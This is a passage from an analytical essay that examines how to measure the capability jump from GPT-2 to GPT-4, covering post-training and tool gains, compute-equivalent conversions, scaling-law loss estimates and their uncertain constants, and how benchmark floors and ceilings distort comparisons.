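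On other measures, the advantage of feedback training disappears. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 38.5% right and the InstructGPT of that size 35.6%. At about 6.7 billion parameters the figures were 8.7% and 5.4%, and the smaller models were all below 3%. Nearly all of the gain came from size, and feedback training did not help. Ouyang and colleagues also found that feedback training lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Mixing in next-token prediction reduced the damage, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

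For GPT-4, OpenAI compared the base model with the post-trained model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Individual scores differed by up to 13 points in either direction, as one would expect from short tests. The post-trained model's 12-point lead on AMC 12, a school maths competition, amounts to three questions out of 25. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pre-training.

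The design of that comparison favours the base model. Each prompt began with sample questions, explanations and answers, so the base model only had to continue the pattern. Showing a model what to do with a question is a large part of what post-training provides. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with essays, where its method probably helped the model that could follow instructions, and reports no comparison for them. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and feedback training brought a large improvement. Feedback training also made GPT-4's stated confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

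Post-training raised scores by 15 points on METR's tasks, compared with 0.3 points on the exams. Situational Awareness reports that METR's scores rose from 5% to 20% and then to nearly 40% with the same base model, so none of the gain came from scale. The figures don't show how much of the rise from 20% to nearly 40% came from further training, from tools or from scaffolding (software that breaks up a task and passes the pieces to the model). They also don't show how much the same help would have improved a much smaller model, because nobody gave it to GPT-2.

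### Compute-equivalent gain

These experiments measure gains in different units, such as raters' preferences, exam marks and completed tasks, so the gains can't be added together. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) tries to convert such gains into training compute. It uses the same method as effective compute, but with a benchmark score instead of loss. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

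The researchers took scores from other people's papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on a technique's gain. If a small model with the technique beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual questions and maths. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tools on those benchmarks is more than 20-fold.

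Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of pre-training, although some techniques made each answer around 100 times more expensive to produce. Situational Awareness sums up the findings as gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. The same technique can do far better or worse than that, depending on the test:

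| Technique | Highest estimates | Other estimates for the same technique |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | Over 7 on question answering, none on translation |
| Looking up similar text | 43 on a set of Wikipedia text | 8 to 17 on general web text, almost none on LAMBADA |
| Examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | About 2 on two other tests |
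| Worked steps in the prompt | Over 67 on joining letters from several words | About 9 on school maths, 1.2 to 2 in a second set of estimates |
| Fine-tuning on maths and science papers | Over 67 on MATH, or 1,700 from a fitted curve | About 5 on GSM-8K and on multiple-choice science questions |
| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on raters' preferences | Over 130 on three benchmarks, none on many others |

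Some of this spread is easy to understand, since a calculator helps with arithmetic and not with prose. Much of the rest comes from the conversion. Suppose that a benchmark score rises by m points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A technique that adds g points is then worth g/m OOMs, so

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/m)

Because m is in the exponent, a small error in it makes a large difference to the result. Davidson and colleagues apply the formula to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with an estimated ten times the compute, so m is 15. An elaborate scaffold called LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler one, a gain equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. If m were 10, the same gain would be equivalent to about 8,000 times the compute. The researchers warn that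 two data points are too few to determine the slope. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in more than compute, so the 15-point gain may not measure the effect of scale.

A technique can therefore get a high value either because it helps a lot or because extra compute helps very little. That probably explains the 1,700 for MATH, which comes from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues call some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high.

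The choice of models also affects the estimates. The high estimates for worked steps rely on PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. It performed worse than a well-balanced model with the same compute would have, which exaggerated the gain. When the researchers repeated the calculation with Anthropic models that they expected to be better balanced, the estimates fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, worked steps raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave 0.05, which would imply that they were harmful. This happened because the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one, which gave the fitted slope the wrong sign.

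The evidence for InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain is also weaker than it looks. That figure is the product of a factor of 30 for imitating contractors' answers and a factor of 130 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Checking it directly would require comparing the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a GPT-3 of about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 30 times the largest in the experiment. The range of sizes that OpenAI actually trained supports a gain of at least 130. The gain was also measured by raters' preferences, which the reinforcement learning was designed to satisfy, so it shows the technique at its best.

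Selective reporting in published papers probably pushes the estimates up further. Developers of a new technique tend to choose tests on which it does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a bigger model when the result is favorable.

Like effective compute, the gain is undefined for some abilities. Davidson and colleagues describe agents that search a file system for a password or set up software on a server. A language model without scaffolding can only return text, so it can't begin such a task at any scale, and the researchers give no figure for the gain. This matters for the jump because acting through other software became one of the main uses of GPT-4.

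### Why the parts cannot simply be added

Aschenbrenner would like to count everything in OOMs, but in Situational Awareness he concedes that the gains from "unhobbling" are "hard to put" on the same scale as compute and algorithms. He leaves them out of his 4.5 to 6 OOMs for the jump and describes them as roughly as large as the growth in compute. Trying to include them shows how much depends on the benchmark:

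| Evidence used for post-training and tools | OOMs added | Total size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's multiple-choice exams | about 0 | 4.5 to 6 |
| The range of 5 to 30 times | 0.7 to 1.5 | 5.2 to 7.5 |
| Raters' preferences for InstructGPT | 3.6 | 8.1 to 9.6 |

The totals range from 4.5 to 9.6 OOMs, a difference of more than 100,000-fold that comes mostly from the choice of evidence in the first column. A forecaster could defend any of the three, perhaps preferring the exams if interested in knowledge or the raters if interested in useful assistants.

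Even on a single benchmark, the gains from separate techniques don't combine regularly. Minerva's developers added majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. By the fitted curves, voting multiplied Minerva's gain by about 700 on MATH and by only 1.2 on GSM-8K. AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that writes code, shows smaller irregularities. As its developers added six techniques one after another, the share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2%. Some steps had no effect or lowered the score, and the order may have affected how much each technique appeared to contribute. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, so that multiplying their gains would overstate the total, but they found too few studies to test this.

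Post-training also interacts with scale. Worked steps usually help large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives more recent evidence from maths problems, applying reinforcement learning to copies of a model from successive stages of pre-training. Copies that could solve more problems within a fixed number of tries before reinforcement learning generally solved more after it. The paper suggests using the earlier score to predict whether reinforcement learning will be worthwhile.

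When two causes interact like this, the share of each depends on the order in which they are counted. For example, GPT-2 would probably have completed none of METR's tasks, even with GPT-4's post-training, tools and scaffolding. If so, counting scale first gives it 5 points (from 0% to base GPT-4's 5%) and everything else 35. Counting the other changes first gives them 0 points, because they don't improve GPT-2's score, and gives scale all 40. The Shapley method averages the two orders, which gives scale 22.5 points and the rest 17.5, but this is only a convention for splitting a joint effect.

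### Exchange rates for reasoning models

The same difficulty returned on a larger scale after GPT-4, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. These models improve with more compute for reinforcement learning and for inference (producing each answer), neither of which is counted in pre-training compute. Ord tried to express both in terms of pre-training, starting with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model.

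Both charts plot scores on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. A 100-fold rise in inference compute takes the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per OOM, while a 100-fold rise in reinforcement-learning compute takes it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per OOM. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOMs for the same gain, and matching 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, is reasonably consistent with this, rising from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs.

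Pre-training comes in through a separate estimate. Ord cites a 2021 paper by Jones and work by Epoch AI for the claim that 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training compute. Doubling those three OOMs gives six for reinforcement learning:

| Pre-training compute | Inference compute | Reinforcement-learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (one GPT level) | about 1,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |
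| 10,000 times (GPT-2 to GPT-4) | about 1,000,000 times | about 1,000,000,000,000 times |

Ord gives only the first row. The second applies his rates twice, because the full jump is two of his levels. Nobody could test the second row, because Ord calculates that gaining even one level through reinforcement learning, starting from xAI's Grok 4, would require a million times that model's training compute and five years of the world's electricity.

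The step from inference to pre-training is the weakest part of the derivation. Jones studied programs that play the board game Hex, and *Situational Awareness* reports his result as 1.2 OOMs of inference for each OOM of training. At that rate, 100 times more training matches about 250 times more inference, not 1,000, and the figure for reinforcement learning falls from a million to about 63,000. The other steps rely on competition maths scores between about 20% and 80%, and Ord notes that some combinations of model and benchmark improve more slowly or level off early. Oxford University's archive lists its version of the paper, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), as not peer reviewed.

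*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply by an Epoch AI researcher, agrees that extra inference often buys more than extra reinforcement learning but doubts the size of the gap, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer reinforcement-learning method gained more than twice as much per OOM as an older one, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. If OpenAI's slope had doubled since o1, reinforcement learning would match inference one for one, and Ord's figure would fall from a million to a thousand.

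The amount of inference needed to reach a given score also changes quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. An exchange rate measured in tokens would therefore have changed more than eightfold in eight months, although the cost in money fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens cost more. For some tasks, including many of METR's, there is no exchange rate, because according to Epoch AI models could not do them with any amount of inference before reinforcement learning.

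## Measuring the jump in prediction loss

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could be measured directly in loss. Any base model has a loss on any text, so the two models could be compared on one scale. This may be simpler than using effective compute, which treats two training runs as equal when they reach the same loss. The difficulty is deciding how much progress a given fall in loss represents.

### Loss and perplexity

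A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. If it gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Here the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

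The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 on that token, about the same as its total loss on ten tokens where it gives the correct one a probability of one in four.

Loss can't fall to zero on real text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. Even a perfect predictor of fair coin tosses would have a loss of 0.69 per toss. The lowest average loss any predictor could reach is the entropy of the text, and a model's reducible loss is its loss minus that entropy.

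### The scaling law and its constants

The best-known formula for loss comes from the DeepMind study that produced Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later extended with terms for time:

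L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They estimated E, the entropy of the text, at 1.69. They fitted the size term, A / N^α, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, and the data term, B / D^β, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and doubling the text removes about 18% of the data term. Neither affects E.

### A worked example

Applying the law to the jump requires an assumption about how each model divides its compute between size and text. Suppose all three models used 20 training tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did. Compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With D = 20N, compute is about 120N², so each compute estimate determines N and D.

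| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters, N | 5.8 billion | 50 billion | 408 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 115 billion | 1 trillion | 8.2 trillion |
| Size term | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Data term | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Predicted loss | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| Reducible loss | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The two steps are nearly equal in compute, at 75-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the step to GPT-3 lowers the loss by 0.25 and the step to GPT-4 by only 0.13. However, each step cuts the reducible loss roughly in half, so the steps are about equal on a logarithmic scale of reducible loss. Whether GPT-3 was the halfway point of the jump therefore depends on which function of loss one chooses.

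The logarithmic scale gives equal steps because of the formula's shape. At a fixed ratio of text to parameters, both error terms are powers of compute, and each OOM removes about 30% of the reducible loss wherever it starts. The formula describes how prediction improves, not whether each halving of the reducible loss brings the same gain in ability.

Plain loss has a worse problem, because no amount of extra compute can lower it again by as much as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did. That jump lowers the predicted loss by 0.38, and GPT-4's predicted loss is only 0.15 above the floor. Multiplying GPT-4's compute by another 5,000, the factor between GPT-2 and GPT-4 in this example, would lower the loss by 0.10.

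### How far to trust the example

These losses are the law's predictions, not the models' measured losses. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, not the assumed 5.8 billion, and it trained on the same text many times, while the formula assumes fresh text. GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter, as Ho and colleagues note. With GPT-3's actual 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 2.00 instead of 1.96. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 then shrinks to about 0.21 and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 grows to 0.17, so the second is about four-fifths of the first rather than half. In that version, part of GPT-4's assumed advantage comes from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens, which the earlier count treated as algorithmic progress.

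The constants are also in doubt. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed about 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. One reason is rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues found β = 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other is that the Hoffmann team's fitting program stopped before it had found the best values, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The printed constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

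Running the example again with each set of constants gives these losses:

| Constants | E | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.69 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| Before rounding | 1.693 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 1.90 |

The step to GPT-4 is about half the step to GPT-3 in every row. The reducible loss is much less certain. GPT-4's is 0.15 with the printed constants and 0.08 with the refit, because the refit has a different floor, E. The refit's standard error on E is 0.03. If E is 0.03 lower and the predicted losses stay fixed, the reducible loss falls by a factor of 2.0 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1.8 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If E is 0.03 higher, the factors are 2.4 and 2.7, and the later step becomes the larger one. This is only a rough check, since changing E in a real fit would change the other constants too. But the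 logarithmic scale depends on a floor that nobody can observe, and it becomes more sensitive to that floor as models improve.

GPT-4's training compute is also far outside the range of the experiments. The largest fixed compute budget Hoffmann and colleagues used was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly four OOMs below GPT-4's estimated total. They saw slight curvature in the relation between compute and the lowest loss, and left it for later work.

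### Why nobody can compare the real losses

A direct measurement would settle some of this, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's loss on any public text. Even if it did, a comparison with GPT-2 would have to account for the tokens, the test text and the kind of model.

Loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-2's about 50,000, so GPT-4 usually needs fewer tokens for the same passage. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead.

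The choice of test text matters more. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained models separately on web pages and on computer code, the losses were above 2 on web pages and below 1 on code, because code is far more predictable. A model's loss therefore depends on the kind of text used to test it. A model may also have been trained on the test text and partly memorised it, which lowers its loss without making it better at anything else. This is a risk for GPT-4, because OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had been accidentally included in its training data.

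Post-training complicates the comparison whichever text is used. It shifts a model's probabilities from how a text is likely to continue towards what an assistant would answer, whereas a forum thread that opens with a question often continues with a complaint or a joke. Feedback training can therefore raise the loss on web text while making the model more useful.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4's loss

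The *GPT-4 Technical Report* does contain one result on loss. OpenAI wanted to know how the model would turn out before paying for the whole run, because it couldn't afford to tune a model of that size by trial and error. Its researchers trained smaller models by the same methods, measured their final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training set, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that scaling can't remove. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the final loss. The prediction was highly accurate.

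A ten-thousandth of GPT-4's estimated compute is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-2. OpenAI therefore extrapolated across about the same gap in raw compute as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the law held. This is strong evidence that loss falls predictably with scale when methods stay the same. But the small models used GPT-4's methods rather than GPT-2's, so the result is little help in measuring the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI also didn't publish the fitted values of a, b and c, and nobody else can run the test because it uses OpenAI's private code.

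OpenAI also tried to predict coding ability this way. It left out the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were good except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, although loss fell steadily over the same range of scale.

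### Lawful, but not linear in ability

Reaction time has the same weakness when used to measure intelligence. A stopwatch measures it on a ratio scale, and people with faster reactions do somewhat better on intelligence tests. But reacting in half the time does not make someone twice as intelligent, and a 50-millisecond improvement need not reflect the same gain in intelligence from a slow starting time as from a fast one. Loss can also be measured exactly, but its relationship to ability is just as unlikely to be linear.

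Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any given skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from giving that answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90% has learned the arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. In the worked example, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowers the loss by about 28 times as much. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in arithmetic, if the one that is worse at arithmetic is better at predicting spelling and common phrases.

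Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in scores. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The printed constants predict a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a gap of about 0.06 before rounding. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks and says that Hoffmann and colleagues therefore checked their conclusions on such tasks too.

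### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI tried to make loss interpretable with a method called the Direct Approach. The method uses loss to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If a model can imitate people over the full length of a task, such as writing a scientific paper, it can presumably do the task.

Reducible loss determines the length. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each token is under both the human and the model's distribution. After each token of human text, the judge compares the two probabilities, and the logarithm of their ratio is the evidence that the token provides. On average this comes to L − E per token, provided that E really is the entropy of the text. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. The length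 needed is therefore roughly

k = 2.2 / (L − E)

With the printed constants, k is about 4 tokens for GPT-2, 8 for GPT-3 and 15 for GPT-4. These lengths are short because they assume an ideal judge. Human readers need far more text, so Epoch AI multiplies k by a correction factor.

This makes the jump look different again. The table shows the same predicted losses on four scales and adds a further 5,000-fold increase in compute beyond GPT-4.

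| Scale | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Whole jump | 5,000 times beyond GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | down 0.25 | down 0.13 | down 0.38 | down 0.10 |
| Perplexity | down 2.0 | down 0.9 | down 2.9 | down 0.6 |
| Reducible loss | divided by 1.9 | divided by 1.9 | divided by 3.6 | divided by 3.5 |
| Tokens needed by an ideal judge | up 4 | up 7 | up 11 | up 38 |

All four scales rank the models in the same order, but progress is slowing down when measured by loss and speeding up when measured by the judge's tokens. On the token scale, the next jump is more than three times the size of the last.

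The judge's scale has the advantage that its numbers measure a length of text. But the judge detects differences from human writing, which may not reflect ability. It might catch a model by its punctuation, which has no bearing on whether the model can do the science, and it would also catch a model that wrote better than people do. Epoch AI therefore treats the method as giving an upper bound on the compute needed, since a model may need less compute to do a task than to imitate a person doing it. The uncertain floor affects this scale too, because GPT-4's length rises from 15 tokens to 26 with the refitted constants. The method also describes base models, while the systems people use have had post-training that deliberately moves them away from imitating ordinary text.

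### Retraining to GPT-2's level

Two public projects test how cheaply anyone can now reach GPT-2's end of the jump, and they define that end differently.

*modded-nanogpt* is a competition to train a model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is the loss of Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, rather than the 1.5-billion-parameter model that forecasters usually mean by "GPT-2". His program took 45 minutes in May 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports a record of 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. The latest record, listed in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), is 77.34 seconds, from June 2026, about 35 times faster than Karpathy's program. The hardware has stayed the same, so the gain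 comes from better methods and from software that uses the chips more fully. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, cautions that the competition misses effects that depend on scale and that contestants tune their methods to the test.

Karpathy's own project, nanochat, targets a benchmark score instead of loss. It defines GPT-2's level as 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks, because OpenAI's original 2019 model got that score. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI's run took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could beat the score in 3.04 hours for about $73, again on eight H100s. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years because of both better methods and cheaper computing. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, lists the latest record as 1.65 hours, set on 14 March 2026. Apidog, a software company, reports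 that this run scored 0.2626 and used changes that an AI agent had found.

The 3.04-hour run gives a rough check on the trend in algorithmic progress. Eight H100s running at a third to a half of peak speed would do about 3 to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, 50 to 140 times fewer than the estimates for GPT-2. The 8.4-month halving time that Ho and colleagues prefer would give about a 1,000-fold reduction over seven years, and the slow end of their interval about a 60-fold one. The result supports the slower end, at least for models as small as GPT-2 and a target based on benchmarks.

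Training a model to "GPT-2's level" on the same eight chips takes 77 seconds by one definition and 99 minutes by the other. Much of that gap comes from which GPT-2 model the race organisers chose as the target. Nobody can hold the same race for GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't published its loss.

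## How benchmark floors and ceilings distort the size of the jump

People usually describe the jump with benchmark scores, which are easier to understand than losses because they refer to tasks that readers recognise, such as exam questions or sums. But a benchmark can only measure ability between a floor and a ceiling. Below the floor or above the ceiling, a model can improve a great deal while its score stays the same.

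The floor is the score of a model with no relevant ability. It is about zero on a test that asks for written answers, and it is the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test, which is 25% with four options. The ceiling is 100% if every question is sound. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 96%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the answers.

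*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU and reported scores for four sizes of GPT-3. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, near the 25% expected from guessing, while the model with 175 billion scored 43.9%. MMLU therefore showed almost no gain from a nearly fivefold increase in size, from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Small models started well above chance and improved more steadily with size on SuperGLUE and on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a story or a set of instructions.

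A model that scores at the floor may still know some of the material. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions, including some of MMLU's practice questions, and it scored 32.4%, beating the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than eight times its size. GPT-2 probably didn't know more law or chemistry than GPT-3, but had learned how to turn what it knew into a choice among four letters.

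### Three models and three tests

An invented example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a model's ability, a, and a question's difficulty, d, and follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the questions gets half of them right, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Suppose three hypothetical models have abilities of −3, 0 and 3, so that the two steps between them are equal. Each model takes three tests, and all the questions within a test have the same difficulty.

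| Test | Ability −3 | Ability 0 | Ability 3 | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −3) | 50% | 95% | 99.8% | Progress has stalled |
| Middle (difficulty 0) | 5% | 50% | 95% | Progress is steady |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | Progress has suddenly taken off |

The equal steps look equal only on the middle test, because its difficulty happens to lie halfway between the abilities of the weakest and strongest models.

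Guessing compresses the bottom of the scale further. If the hard test had four options per question, the scores would be about 25%, 29% and 62.5%, and the first step would shrink from about 5 points to 3. A short test hides even more of the difference between models. The weakest model has about a 1 in 400 chance of answering each hard question correctly without options to guess from, so it would score exactly zero on a test of 100 such questions nearly four times in five. The strongest model would get a perfect score on a 100-question version of the easy test just as often.

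In this example, a forecaster could recover the equal steps by converting each score to the logarithm of its odds, which turns 5%, 50% and 95% back into about −3, 0 and 3. On that scale, going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, while going from 50% to 55% is a gain of only 0.2. This fits Epoch AI's remark that the gain from 90% to 95% is arguably more significant. The conversion works on real tests only if they behave like the invented ones.

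### The scores that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 share

Few tests have published scores for more than one of the three models. The table draws on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, the GPT-3 paper (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), the GPT-4 Technical Report, and the MMLU paper. "Examples" means that the prompt included solved questions. A cell is blank where none of these sources gives a score.

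| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0 | 63.2% (no examples, filtered) | 76.2% (no examples), 86.4% (examples) | | over 95% |
| CoQA (questions about documents) | about 0 | 55 (no examples) | 81.5 (no examples), 85.0 (examples) | | |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 70.7% (no examples) | 88.3% (no examples), 88.6% (examples) | | over 92% |
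| MMLU (57 subjects) | 25% | 32.4% (fine-tuned) | 43.9% (5 examples) | 86.4% (5 examples) | 89.8% (estimate for experts) |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 25% | | 79.3% (examples) | 95.3% (10 examples) | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande (a harder Winograd) | 50% | | 77.7% (examples) | 87.5% (5 examples) | 94.0% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | about 25% | | 51.5% (examples) | 96.3% (25 examples) | |

MMLU is the only test with scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, but GPT-2 was fine-tuned for that comparison and GPT-3 was not. The GPT-3 paper also quotes a HellaSwag score of 75.4% for a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model is another group's, though it is easy to mistake for GPT-2 because it is the same size.

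Test conditions can change the gap between two models as much as scale does. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 scored 63.2% on LAMBADA with a filter that stopped it from choosing words that could not end the passage, and 52.7% without it. GPT-3 scored 10 points higher when its prompt included examples showing that the answer was a single final word. The gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is therefore from 13 to 34 points, depending on which scores one compares.

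LAMBADA results also include perplexity on the missing word, which was 8.6 for GPT-2 and 3.0 for GPT-3 without examples. The probability that the model typically gave the right word therefore almost tripled, from about 12% to 33%, while accuracy rose by about a fifth. With examples, GPT-3's perplexity was 1.9, within the range of 1 to 2 that OpenAI gives for people, but its accuracy was about 9 points below theirs.

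The four tests that GPT-3 and GPT-4 share can be used to check the logistic conversion. The last column of the table below shows the log odds after removing the correct answers expected from guessing.

| Test | GPT-3 to GPT-4, percentage points | GPT-3 to GPT-4, log odds |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 44.8 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 9.8 | 0.9 |

If these tests all measured one ability, as the invented tests did, the four numbers in the last column would be roughly equal. Instead, the largest step is about four times the smallest, only slightly narrower than the spread in percentage points. The tests cover different skills, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were given different numbers of examples, and GPT-4 had post-training. Correcting for the curve does not remove these differences.

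The conversion also depends on the ceiling, which nobody knows exactly. HellaSwag's step of 1.7 assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If the real limit is the human score of 95.6% because the remaining questions are faulty, GPT-4 is 0.3 points below it, and the step becomes 4.3, the largest of the four. Like the floor under the loss, the ceiling affects the result more as models improve.

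### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then climbed. For instance, GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

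One of their cases, the Word in Context benchmark, had already misled OpenAI. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

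The thresholds that Wei and colleagues list for ordinary prompts with examples range from 1.3 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-2 lies below that range and GPT-4 above it, so at face value the jump crosses all these thresholds.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden rises come mostly from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

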